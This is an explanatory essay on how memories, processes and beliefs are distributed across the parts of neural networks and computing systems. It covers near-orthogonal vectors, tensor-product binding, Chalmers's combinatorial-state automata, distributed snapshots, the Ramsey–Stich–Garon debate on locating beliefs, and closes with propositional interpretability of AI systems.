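Spontaneous recovery is evidence that memories share weights, but its absence doesn't show that they have separate ones. If we cut the first weight of the two-memory network and then retrain it on x₁ alone, making the smallest change that restores the correct output, the first row becomes (¼, ¼, 1¼, ¼). The network recalls the first memory perfectly again, but its output for the second is still (½, −1). If we do the same with the overlapping pair and its corrected weights, the cut reduces the first output from 1 to ⅔ for both memories, and retraining on x₁ raises it to ⅚ for the second. The unrehearsed memory recovers only if its input overlaps with the rehearsed one.

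### More directions than axes

Giving each memory its own column requires at least as many input units as memories. In four dimensions, only four directions can be perpendicular to one another, and a fifth input must be a weighted sum of those four. A network that stores more memories than it has input units can still keep interference low if its inputs are *nearly* perpendicular. Luisto (2025) explains in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* that allowing dot products between −0.1 and 0.1 for vectors of length 1 means allowing angles between 84 and 96 degrees.

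High-dimensional spaces have a great deal of room for such directions. Build each direction from d entries of equal size with random signs. The dot product of two of them is an average of d random signs, most of which cancel, so its typical size is only 1/√d. In 10,000 dimensions that is 0.01, and a value of 0.1 is ten times the typical size and absurdly unlikely. Counting the pairs that could go wrong shows that about

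e^(dε²/4)

directions fit if we allow dot products of up to ε. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, this comes to some 70 billion directions, in a space with 10,000 axes.

"Exponentially many" can mislead. For d = 1,000 and the same ε, the formula guarantees only 12 directions, fewer than the number of axes. Luisto notes that standard results of this kind give poor estimates at the sizes common in language models, such as 768 or 1,024 dimensions. *Representational Capacity* (2026) gives the example of Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces. Even a tightened formula allows only about 277 directions at the overlap considered there. The paper's explanation for the gap is that training finds far better arrangements than chance does. But training doesn't push all overlap towards zero. Luisto measured an average overlap of 0.27 between the word-piece vectors of GPT-2,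 an older model. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that overlap between related features is useful, much as Hinton and colleagues had said.

*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) warns that directions stored in huge numbers may be unreadable when many are active at once. If ten other features are active, and each overlaps the feature being read by 0.1 with the same sign, their interference adds up to 1, as much as the feature itself contributes.

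A network can gain a lot by tolerating some interference. Barnfield and colleagues considered a square grid of d × d weights whose output only has to be closer to the right answer than to any other stored answer. For random inputs and outputs, they proved that the number of pairs n that fit is given by

d² = 2n ln n

when d is large. For d = 1,000 this is roughly 46,000 pairs, or 46 for each input unit. Simply adding outer products is less efficient, and they proved that it works once d² exceeds 8n ln n.

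Extra directions make it harder to say which features are present. Among the two-memory network's four original axes and the four new directions, no two have a dot product larger than ½. But the state (½, ½, ½, ½) can be described either as the first new direction at full strength or as all four original axes at half strength. The four original axes alone would allow only one description, but with all eight directions we need a further reason to prefer one, such as an expectation that few features are active at a time.

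### Sharing units among words and positions

Interference can also stay low without any geometry of directions, if later units are strict about their evidence. Hinton and colleagues analysed a simplified version of their word network in which each middle unit responds to a whole set of words and excites every feature of meaning that any of those words has. A feature turns on only if all the active middle units excite it. The correct features always pass this test, and a wrong one passes only by coincidence, with probability

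(1 − (1 − p)ʷ⁻¹)ᵘ

where p is the fraction of words that have the feature, w is the number of words that share a unit, and u is the number of units active for a word. The table gives the results for p = 1% and u = 10.

| Words sharing each middle unit | Words stored per middle unit | Chance that a wrong feature turns on |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 0.001% |
| 80 | 8 | 0.24% |
| 160 | 16 | 10% |

With 40 words to a unit, no unit reveals which word is present, yet ten units together almost always give the right meaning.

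Coarse coding works in the same way for positions. Its accuracy grows as n · rᵏ⁻¹, for n units with zones of radius r in k dimensions. The formula comes from counting the zone boundaries that a moving dot crosses. Suppose 10,000 units cover a square with sides of length 1. In a local code, they could form a 100 by 100 grid of small zones, and a dot crossing the square would pass through 100 of them. If each unit instead has a circular zone of radius 0.1, centred at random, the dot enters every zone whose centre is within 0.1 of its path. Those centres lie in a strip with an area of 0.2, so the dot enters about 2,000 zones and crosses each boundary twice. The code changes about 4,000 times, which makes it 40 times as accurate as the grid. In more dimensions, the strip becomes a tube whose cross-section grows as rᵏ⁻¹.

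Any one position activates about 314 units, and losing one unit removes two boundaries out of thousands. The zones can't grow without limit, though. Hinton and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a zone's diameter should be similar to the distance between dots that are present together, which here would be about 0.2.

### Binding fillers to roles

Adding patterns together creates the binding problem, since the sum of the patterns for Ann and Bob could mean either "Ann thanks Bob" or "Bob thanks Ann". One solution is to give each role its own group of units, one for the person thanking and one for the person being thanked. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed distributing the roles as well, so that each role is a pattern and so is each *filler*, the item that occupies the role. To bind a filler to a role, the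 network multiplies every entry of one pattern by every entry of the other. It then adds the bindings together over the same set of units.

Let Ann be (2, 1) and Bob (1, 2), and let the role of thanker be (1, 1) and the role of thanked be (1, −1). Four units hold the result:

| | First pair of units | Second pair of units |
|---|---|---|
| Ann as thanker | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Bob as thanked | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |
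| **"Ann thanks Bob"** | 3, 1 | 3, −1 |
| **"Bob thanks Ann"** | 3, −1 | 3, 1 |

The two sentences now have different patterns. In the first, half the sum of each pair gives (2, 1), which is Ann, the person thanking. Half the difference gives (1, 2), which is Bob, the person being thanked. Both results are exact, even though each of the four units depends on both people.

The arithmetic is the same as in the two-memory network, with roles as the inputs and fillers as the outputs, but the sum of outer products is now in the activations instead of the weights. The answer about location is also the same. If the roles were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the thanker would occupy the first unit of each pair and the person thanked the second. With the roles above, each role corresponds to a direction.

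Extraction is exact as long as no role's pattern is a weighted sum of the others, which requires at least as many role units as roles. With more roles than role units, Smolensky says, the representation "saturates gracefully". Even when extraction is exact, adding strings together raises the binding problem again at the level of whole strings. With separate roles for the first and second letters, the strings *ax* and *by* together produce the same total pattern as *ay* and *bx*.

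Smolensky designed these representations by hand, partly in reply to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's objection that such networks could not represent structure adequately. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) looked for such representations in trained networks. They first trained small networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers, then replaced the networks' internal states with role-and-filler patterns built to imitate them. The networks still produced the correct output 99.97% of the time, which is evidence that they use this structure, not just that an observer can read it. For large language models reading sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", the imitations accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the internal states. This fit was looser, and the researchers chose the roles themselves and tested only one type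 of sentence.

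## How the states and transitions of a process are spread over parts

The patterns described so far stand for single items, such as a word, a memory or a sentence. A process, such as counting or working out a sum, passes through a series of states according to rules. To locate a process, we have to find the vehicle for each state and whatever makes one state lead to the next.

### States without parts

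The simplest formal description of a process is a *finite-state automaton*. It has a list of states and a rule for which state follows which, and it may have inputs and outputs. Each state is a single label with no parts. A counter that runs from 0 to 3 and then starts again is an automaton with four states and the rule 0 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 0.

A physical system *implements* an automaton if we can match its physical states to the formal ones so that the transitions correspond. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that this condition is far too easy to meet. Over seven minutes, a rock's exact physical state never repeats, so we can call its states in successive minutes s₁ to s₇. If A means "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B means "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as would an automaton that alternates between two states. With other groupings, the same rock would match any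 automaton without inputs.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objected that the rock's transitions are accidents of one particular run, since it might have done something else in slightly different surroundings. A real implementation has to make the right transition however it reached a state, and this must also hold for states it never happens to enter.

He then showed that even this is easy to arrange. Suppose a system contains a clock that reliably steps through 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a part that keeps whatever setting it is given, as a scratched rock keeps its marks. Suppose also that an automaton has four states, where A alternates with B, and C with D. Odd clock readings can count as A and even ones as B when the setting is 1, and as C and D when it is 2. Every transition is then reliable, including those between C and D, even if the setting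 never leaves 1. Any system with such a clock and setting therefore implements every automaton without inputs.

Inputs and outputs help less than one might expect in locating the steps of a process within a device. Chalmers compares an automaton that always outputs 0 with one that tests whether its input is a prime number and then outputs 0 in either case. A device built as the first also implements the second, provided that it has a setting and keeps a record of its inputs. The description of the second automaton therefore fits a device that does no testing, so we can hardly use it to find where in a device the testing happens.

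### States with parts

Chalmers's solution was to describe a process with a *combinatorial-state automaton*, or CSA. Its state is a list of *substates*, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], each of which can take a limited number of values. Each substate has its own rule, which may depend on all the current substates and on the input I:

next Sⁱ = fᵢ(S¹, S², …, Sⁿ, I)

An artificial neural network fits this scheme if we round its activations to a finite number of values. The activations are the substates, and the weights help determine the rules.

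The counter can be written in this form with two binary digits, a twos bit and a units bit. At each step the units bit flips, and the twos bit flips only if the units bit was 1. The counter can be built with two switches, one for each bit, or with a single dial that makes a quarter turn at each step.

| Count | Twos switch | Units switch | Dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | North |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | East |
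| 2 | 1 | 0 | South |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | West |

With two switches, the process is distributed because each state is a combination of substates in separate parts, and what at least one part does next depends on another part. If each switch flipped on its own schedule, there would be two separate processes. Here the twos switch depends on the units switch, and the link between them works like carrying a digit in addition. The count of 2 is in neither switch alone, and the rule that turns 1 into 2 is partly in that link.

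For a physical system to implement a CSA, Chalmers requires that its internal state can be divided into substates that each match a substate of the automaton, and that its inputs and outputs can be matched in a similar way. For every formal transition, being in the corresponding physical state and receiving the corresponding input must cause the system to enter the right next state and give the right output. He also requires each substate to belong to a distinct physical region.

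### Why the dial has no place for a bit

Without that last requirement, the dial would implement the two-part automaton despite having one moving part. We could define "the twos bit is 1" as "the dial points south or west", and "the units bit is 1" as "the dial points east or west". Each bit would then have a value at every position, and every transition would come out right, even if somebody turned the dial by hand. Chalmers proves that, without the requirement, any system that implements a CSA's corresponding finite-state automaton, with one label for each combination of substates, would implement the CSA too. The CSA's additional structure would then place no constraint on the physical system.

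Writing the state as a list doesn't restore the structure. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, points out that a single number can encode a whole list, with each substate as the exponent of a different prime. If we use 2 for the twos bit and 3 for the units bit, the counter runs through 2⁰3⁰ = 1, 2⁰3¹ = 3, 2¹3⁰ = 2 and 2¹3¹ = 6. Factorising the number recovers both bits, so the lists and the numbers describe the same transitions, and whatever distinguishes the switches from the dial has to be physical.

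Damage shows this physical difference. If the twos switch jams at 0, the counter alternates between 0 and 1, so it has lost one bit and kept the other. If the units switch jams at 1, the counter alternates between 1 and 3. The dial can't lose one bit and keep the other, because it has a position for each count rather than a separate part for each bit. If it jams, both bits stop. If a worn catch makes it skip west, it loses the count of 3 but still goes through the other counts, with both bits taking both values.

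An observer can still read both bits from the dial. The earlier network with two memories raised the possibility that a content without its own part might still have a direction. The twos bit has one, because a diagonal line across the dial's face separates north and east from south and west. No straight line separates east and west from north and south, so the units bit has no direction.

### Does every part need its own region?

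Chalmers admitted that requiring substates to occupy distinct regions may be too strict. Computers with virtual memory move a value to wherever there is free space and keep a *pointer*, a record of its current address, so the value always has a location but not a permanent one. He suggested that a weaker kind of independence might be enough. Alternatively, we could say that the computer implements a larger automaton whose substates include the pointers and memory cells, all in fixed places, and then show mathematically how the original automaton relates to the larger one.

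Sprevak gives cases in which substates overlap in space. AM radio signals at different frequencies pass through the same air. In a mercury delay line, an early form of computer memory, pulses pass through the same mercury and differ only in their timing. These signals still seem to have separate vehicles, because each can vary and have effects independently of the others. A receiver can pick out one radio station, for example, and interference can disrupt one station without affecting another. Occupying separate regions is only the most familiar way for signals to have this independence.

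The claim that separate regions are enough to rule out spurious implementations is more controversial. Chalmers himself found that a system with separate regions could still be a spurious implementation if every region held a complete copy of what all the regions contained at the previous step. But a system with three such regions would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps, so he concluded that no realistic system could work this way. He still thought that a proper definition should exclude such systems, perhaps by requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but he left the details open.

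Sprevak thinks that ordinary objects can pass the test. He divides an object into adjoining regions, applies Putnam's argument to each and treats whatever crosses their borders as inputs and outputs. This reproduces one run of the automaton, but it is doubtful that it reproduces what the automaton would have done otherwise. Suppose two regions of a rock represent the two switches, each following its own internal schedule. If something changed the first from 0 to 1, the second would have to flip at the next step, and nothing in its schedule would make it do so. Sprevak writes that securing such conditional behaviour is "not hard", but he gives no construction. Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, also suggests that finite CSAs without inputs have trivial implementations, very similar to those the formalism was meant to avoid.

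Brown also complains that a CSA can perform any computation in a single step. Each rule may be any function of the whole list, so one CSA could multiply two long numbers in one step. It would have places for the numbers and the product but none for the intermediate sums, because it wouldn't compute any. Sprevak notes that translating a Turing machine into a CSA also loses detail. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a head that follows instructions and a tape that holds symbols. In the CSA, the head and the squares of the tape all become entries in one list, with nothing to mark which entries hold data and which control the machine.

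### One gate, two computations

After dividing a system into regions, we still have to decide which physical states of each region count as the same. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* describes an electrical device with two inputs and one output. It emits more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, less than 2.5 if both are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 otherwise. The table shows how the device behaves if we count only voltages above 5 as 1, and how it behaves if we count all voltages above 2.5 as 1.

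| Input voltages | Output voltage | 1 means above 5 V | 1 means above 2.5 V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 1 and 8 | 3 | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 3 and 3 | 3 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 8 and 8 | 8 | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The device is an AND gate with the higher threshold (its output is 1 only if both inputs are 1) and an OR gate with the lower threshold (its output is 1 if either input is 1). Both descriptions are reliably true of the same wires at the same time, so an investigator could know exactly which part of a circuit performs an operation and still have a choice about which operation it is.

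In *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?*, Scheutz (2001) proposed a stricter definition of implementation. As Shagrir explains it, the grouping of physical states must come from an established physical theory, such as circuit theory, and not be invented for the purpose. That would exclude Putnam's groupings of a rock's states. It doesn't exclude Shagrir's device, because under a theory that includes its three voltage levels, the device is a three-valued gate, and both the AND gate and the OR gate follow from that. Shagrir credits Peter Godfrey-Smith with another restriction, that the physical states in a group must resemble one another. This would count against a units bit on the dial, which groups opposite positions together, but it allows both readings of the gate.

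Shagrir adds that an engineer can settle the matter by appealing to what the device is for. Someone who hopes to explain minds entirely in terms of computation can't, because purposes are among the things they have to explain.

### Money in transit

To describe a process as a CSA, we also have to assume that all its parts together have a state at each step. This is hard to establish in a *distributed system*, a set of computers or programs that communicate by messages, because the parts have no common clock and messages take an unpredictable time to arrive.

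Fatourou's *Global Snapshots* uses the example of counting the money in a bank whose branches send transfers to one another. Suppose account A holds 100 and account B holds 50, and A sends 30 to B. While the transfer is in transit, A holds 70 and B holds 50, so the accounts add up to 120. The bank still has 150, because the other 30 is in the *channel*, the connection that carries messages from A to B. A *global state* of the bank must therefore include the channels as well as the accounts.

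An auditor who can't read all the parts simultaneously may get the wrong total. Reading A before it sends the money and B after the money arrives gives 100 + 80 = 180, because the record includes the transfer's arrival but not its departure. A *cut* is a choice of one recording point for each part, and it is *consistent* if it includes every event that causally preceded any event it includes. Reading A after it sends the money and B before the money arrives is consistent, and gives the correct total if the auditor also counts the 30 in the channel.

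Danilecki's *Consistent snapshots of global state*, from the notes to a course on distributed computing, defines "causally before" exactly. One event is causally before another if it happens earlier in the same process, if it is the sending of a message and the other is the receipt of that message, or if a chain of such steps leads from it to the other. This gives only a *partial order*, because some pairs of events have no chain between them in either direction. For example, if A and B each send a transfer before hearing from the other, neither sending is causally before the other.

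According to *State Transitions of Distributed Systems*, even complete logs from every part would leave the order of such events open. They would determine which events could have influenced which, but many different sequences would fit. This reflects the assumption that clocks may drift and messages may take any length of time. Where engineers can keep clocks closely synchronised or limit the delays, they can often recover more of the order. (The philosopher Daniel Dennett has argued that there need be no exact place or time in the brain at which something becomes conscious.)

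### A snapshot of a state that never occurred

Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, devised a way to record a consistent global state of a distributed system without stopping it. They compared the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds with several cameras. The photographs can't all be taken at the same moment and the birds keep moving, yet the combined picture has to make sense.

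Their method assumes that each channel delivers messages in the order in which they were sent. One process starts by recording its own state, then sends a special message called a *marker* along each of its outgoing channels before sending anything else. When another process receives its first marker, it records its own state, records the channel the marker came on as empty, and sends markers of its own in the same way. For each of its other incoming channels, a process records the messages that arrive after it has recorded its own state and before that channel's marker arrives. The markers separate messages sent before the sender recorded its state from those sent after, so the recorded states cannot include a message's arrival without also including its departure.

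In the bank, suppose A records its balance of 100, sends a marker to B and then sends B 30. Before the marker arrives, B sends 20 to A, and A receives it.

| | Account A | In transit to B | In transit to A | Account B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A records its balance | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| A sends 30 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| B sends 20 | 70 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| A receives 20 | 90 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| **Completed snapshot** | 100 | 0 | 20 | 30 |

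When the marker reaches B, B records its balance as 30 and the channel from A as empty, and sends a marker back. A then records the 20 that arrived before this second marker. The snapshot adds up to 150, but the bank was never in that state, because A no longer held 100 by the time B sent its 20.

The snapshot is still meaningful. The two sendings could not have influenced each other, so swapping them would not change the bank's final state. If B had sent its 20 first, the bank would have passed through the state in the snapshot. Chandy and Lamport proved that, in general, the system could have reached the recorded state from the state in which recording began, and could have gone on from there to the state in which recording ended.

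Such a snapshot can detect any condition that is permanent once it arises. One example is *deadlock*, in which processes are stuck because each is waiting for another. If the snapshot shows a deadlock, the system is deadlocked by the time the recording ends. If it shows none, the system wasn't deadlocked when the recording began. For a condition that comes and goes, the snapshot shows only that it could have occurred. Deadlock is also an example of a state that isn't located in any single process, because a process waiting for a message looks the same whether or not the message will ever come.

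### What a choice of parts settles

Once we have chosen the parts of a system and decided which of their physical states count as the same, many questions about where something is in a process have definite answers. In the counter with two switches, the units switch carries the units bit, and an observer can decode the bit from it. The counter needs this switch to count past 1, and the twos switch uses it at every step. In the bank, the accounts and channels together carry the total, and an auditor can decode it only from a consistent cut. But nothing in the bank uses the total unless some process collects it, for example to check for missing money. Without such a process, the bank has a total but doesn't represent it under the stricter definition of representation, which requires the system to use a state as standing for something.

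Even after the parts are chosen, the order of events that could not influence each other may remain open, as may the choice between AND and OR. The investigator also chooses the level of detail. *State Transitions of Distributed Systems* describes a process that runs through a loop every time it receives a message. A designer can treat the whole loop as one event or each pass through it as a separate event, so whether the system has a state halfway through the loop is, in the document's words, "a design decision".

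For a machine, the blueprint usually determines the parts. For a brain or a trained network, one option is to identify the parts from the physical mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) describes Chalmers's requirement of separate components as a step in that direction. Miłkowski (2011), in *Beyond Formal Structure*, goes further and argues that we can tell which mechanism a system has from its breakdowns and timing. He imagines a Turing machine made of steel and rubber whose worn head tears its paper tape. A CSA of only the machine's logical states can describe the computation correctly, but it can't predict the tear because wear isn't among its substates. His other example is a laptop that runs an old Macintosh's word processor by imitating the Macintosh. The laptop can fail because of a fault in the imitation program, which the original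 doesn't have.

Sprevak prefers to decide which parts count as independent by what they represent. That may be reasonable in a theory of computation, but it is awkward for anyone trying to find out where a representation is, because they would already need to know what the parts represent in order to choose them.

Chalmers accepts that most systems implement several automata and that our purposes may determine which of them we describe, but he holds that whether a system implements a particular one is objective. That seems right for any description that specifies in advance a set of parts and a grouping of their states, because we can use it to predict what will happen if someone changes one part and leaves the others alone. Flipping the units switch from 0 to 1 should make the twos switch flip at the next step, and if it doesn't, the description is wrong. Researchers test proposed matches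 between an algorithm and the parts of a trained network in much the same way.

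## Whether a single belief can be singled out in a network

People explain each other's behaviour by citing particular beliefs. A man hurries to a shop because he believes it closes at six. If such explanations are right, there should be something in his head that corresponds to that belief and not to his other beliefs. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some neural networks store information in such a way that nothing in them corresponds to one particular belief. If human memory works like those networks, they concluded, there are no beliefs as we ordinarily understand them.

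### Beliefs one at a time

Beliefs and desires are *propositional attitudes*, meaning attitudes towards something that can be true or false, such as that the shop closes at six. Ramsey and colleagues hold that everyday psychology treats these attitudes as "functionally discrete" states that have content and help to cause behaviour and other attitudes. They call this cluster of claims *propositional modularity*.

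We think people can gain or lose a single belief. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. We also think a belief can influence what someone thinks or does on one occasion but not on another. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to infer that the butler is lying, and most of us would assume there is a fact about whether only one of them did or both did.

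Egan (1995) points out in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that people rarely gain or lose one belief without gaining or losing others. For example, someone who forgets having unplugged the phone also forgets having unplugged something. With that qualification, Egan accepts that everyday psychology involves something like propositional modularity.

Individual beliefs are easy to single out in older models of memory. In a *semantic network*, each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. Deleting the proposition that cats have paws means deleting one node, and a search through the network may end without reaching that node.

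### Two small networks

Ramsey and colleagues built a network, Network A, that has no such nodes. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, as is usual, it has 68 weights. It also has five *biases*, constants that the hidden and output units add to their summed inputs. Ramsey and colleagues trained the network to judge 16 propositions about dogs, cats and fish, of which ten were true and six were false. They used backpropagation, a method that repeatedly adjusts the weights and biases to reduce errors, and stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

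Each proposition has a code of 16 digits, eight for the animal and eight for the property. The table shows some of them.

| Proposition | Animal | Property | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | True |
| Dogs have paws | 11000011 | 00110011 | True |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | True |
| Cats have paws | 11001100 | 00110011 | True |
| Fish have fleas | 11110000 | 00111111 | False |
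| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | True |

The trained network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not among the 16.

Every answer a network gives depends on many weights, biases and hidden units, each of which helps encode many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that "it simply makes no sense" to ask whether the representation of one particular proposition played a causal role in an answer.

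They then trained Network B in the same way on the same 16 propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no part of Network B stood out as the representation of the added proposition. In everyday psychology, we generalise about people who believe that dogs have fur. Countless different networks could store that information, but Ramsey and colleagues also argued that these networks share no feature of their units and weights that we could use to generalise about them.

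The comparison between the two networks is weaker evidence than it looks. Backpropagation normally starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the *same* 16 propositions could also end up with very different weights. Training Network A a little further on the extra proposition and comparing its weights before and after would better show what that proposition changes.

Ramsey and colleagues' thesis is conditional. It covers only models that meet three conditions, and they did not claim that human memory works like this. The information must be widely distributed over the weights and biases. The hidden units must have no straightforward meaning of their own, as in the models Smolensky (1988) described in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, whose variables correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. The network must also be a model of thinking itself,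 because if it were only a model of how brain tissue runs a semantic network, beliefs would survive as nodes of the semantic network.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one reply that networks like these two, in which signals travel only forwards, are too weak to explain even short-term memory. This makes the conditional less relevant to people, but doesn't refute it.

### A separate role without a separate place

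Egan breaks the argument into steps and rejects the second. The first step is the claim that no separate part of the network represents any single proposition. The second is the inference that no single proposition's representation can play a causal role. That inference holds only if a representation must be a separate part of the network to have effects of its own, and Egan finds no argument for that in the 1990 paper.

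Egan draws a comparison with the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which can have a distinct role in genetics even if the chemical structure behind it has no distinct role in biochemistry. The example is a poor one, because biochemists had traced the disease to a single altered amino acid in haemoglobin decades before Egan wrote, but the logical point doesn't depend on the example.

Forster and Saidel offered a counterexample to the 1990 argument in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*. They read the argument as assuming that if the units and connections that encode one representation are active, then every other representation they encode is active too. Their counterexample is a simple distributed network in which, according to Egan, one can add or delete a single representation.

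The earlier network with two memories and eight weights shows how this can happen. Suppose one memory is that the hotel is closed, the other is that the train is out of service, and the first output unit stands for the conclusion that the butler is lying. Both memories turn this unit on, and we can erase either one by subtracting its contribution to each weight. The table shows the unit's activation when the network receives the hotel cue, the train cue, or the sum of the two.

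| Cue | Intact network | Hotel memory erased | Train memory erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Train | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 |

When the cue is the hotel, the conclusion depends on the hotel memory and not on the train memory, although the same weights store both. This dependence shows only when someone erases a memory. Tracing the signals would not reveal it, because the only two connections to this unit with nonzero weights carry exactly the same signals whether the cue is the hotel or the train.

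A defender of the 1990 argument could reply that this network is not really distributed, because under a different choice of axes, each memory has its own column of weights. On this view, the memories have separate causal roles only because they are stored in separate places.

Network A is a harder case because it has separate input units for animals and properties. The codes for "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have paws" therefore add up to the same total as the codes for "Dogs have paws" and "Cats have fur". Changing the weights so that a hidden unit receives a different sum for one of these four propositions must also change the sum for at least one of the others, so no choice of axes for the input gives each proposition its own column.

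Even so, an engineer could make Network A lose a single answer by adding a fifth hidden unit. This unit would receive a weight of 1 from each input that is on in the code for "Dogs have fur" and −1 from each of the others, so its sum would be 8 for that proposition and at most 7 for any other code. With a threshold of 7.5, the unit would respond only to "Dogs have fur", and a strong negative weight to the output unit would change that answer to "false" without changing any others. So a network can lose one answer even if no separate part of it represented the proposition.

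It is less clear that the network has lost a *belief*. Someone who stopped believing that dogs have fur would also stop expecting to find dog hair on the sofa, but Network A never infers one stored proposition from another. For the same reason, it is a poor test of the Clouseau case, where the question is which of two beliefs led to a third.

### Which belief did the work?

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a way to identify which belief caused an action without finding a separate part of the network for each belief. He counts a belief as a cause if the agent would not have performed the action without it. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. They would not have called without the belief that there had been a crash, but they would still have called without the belief that cats have fur.

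Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, replied that this test fails when a second belief could have led to the same conclusion. Suppose Clouseau draws his conclusion from the belief about the train, and the belief about the hotel never comes to mind. If he had lacked the train belief, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. In that case, Clark's test wrongly implies that the train belief was not the cause. The bottom row of the table above shows a related problem. With both cues present, erasing either memory leaves the unit on, so an observer who recorded only whether it was on would conclude that neither memory mattered.

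Stich's objection defeats the simple test, but it applies to any system with a backup, including a semantic network or an array of disks. One remedy is to hold the backup in its actual state. If we keep the hotel belief idle and remove the train belief, the conclusion should disappear. This assumes that we can control the two beliefs independently, which is the point in dispute for a network like Network A.

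Hu and colleagues cite work on language models in which researchers removed *attention heads*, components that carry information from one position in a text to another, and later components partly made up for the loss. The amount of compensation varied by input. If removing a component changes little, that is therefore weak evidence that the model wasn't using it.

### Patterns, dispositions and clusters

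Other critics looked for beliefs in the activations of the hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. That pattern is a point in four-dimensional space, and we could call that point the belief that dogs have fur.

Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs are standing knowledge, whereas the pattern of activation for a proposition lasts only while the network is processing it. A network also has only one such pattern at a time, but people have many beliefs at once.

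A *disposition* to produce the pattern would persist even when the network was idle, just as a dry sugar cube is still soluble. Ramsey and colleagues accepted this, but objected that the dispositions cannot act separately, since the same weights are responsible for all of them.

Egan sees no need for one account to cover both active beliefs and merely stored ones. Theories that treat thinking as symbol manipulation don't have such an account either, because no system has room for a separate symbol structure for every stored belief. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives a reason why the number of stored beliefs may even be infinite. Anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. If each belief needed its own part of the system, even a semantic network could not have all the beliefs we would ordinarily credit it with. Ramsey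 and colleagues could restrict the requirement to basic beliefs, but they would then have to say which beliefs are basic.

Clusters of activation patterns offer another way to single out a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Nicholas Shea argued in 2007 that the content of a distributed representation depends on how activation patterns group together in activation space and how the groups relate to each other. The encyclopedia also describes Laakso and Cottrell's finding that networks with different structures developed strongly similar activation patterns when trained on the same task. This weakens the claim that networks storing the same information have nothing relevant in common, because their activations can be arranged alike even when their individual weights look unrelated.

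Clusters still don't fully match everyday beliefs, though. Like single patterns, they consist of passing states, and a cluster might well correspond to dogs in general rather than to the proposition that dogs have fur.

### Would there be no beliefs?

Even if the argument succeeds up to this point, and human memory has no separate states of the kind that everyday psychology describes, it doesn't follow that there are no beliefs. A theory can be badly wrong about things that exist, as Ptolemy's was about the planets, or it can describe something that doesn't exist, such as phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning materials released. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that there is no general rule for telling these cases apart, and judged that beliefs would be more like phlogiston.

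Stich later doubted this step, because it depends on what the word "belief" refers to. On a simple version of one theory, it refers to whatever fits nearly everything people say about beliefs. A few mistakes in what people say would then show that there are no beliefs, and by the same reasoning hardly anything in current science would exist either. On a rival theory, the word refers to whatever kind of state people were trying to pick out, however wrong they were about it. It is then hard to see how any discovery could show that beliefs don't exist, and we might even have to say that phlogiston exists and is oxygen. Stich now thinks that neither theory is correct for such cases, and that the claim that there are no beliefs is very likely neither true nor false.

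The most dramatic conclusion seems to fail here. But the networks could still show that people are wrong about how beliefs are stored, which matters more for locating a belief.

### Finding beliefs in language models

The old dispute has become practical, because researchers want to know what AI systems believe and want. Chalmers calls the attempt to explain AI systems in these terms *propositional interpretability*. It requires identifying whole propositions as well as active concepts, because the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". It also requires identifying the system's attitude toward a proposition, since a system that represents an earthquake might be predicting it or aiming to cause it.

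Chalmers's long-term goal is *thought logging*, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning the game and a judgement, held with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win. Chalmers decides what belongs in the log by considering both the information a state carries and how the system uses it, as many recent theories of representation do.

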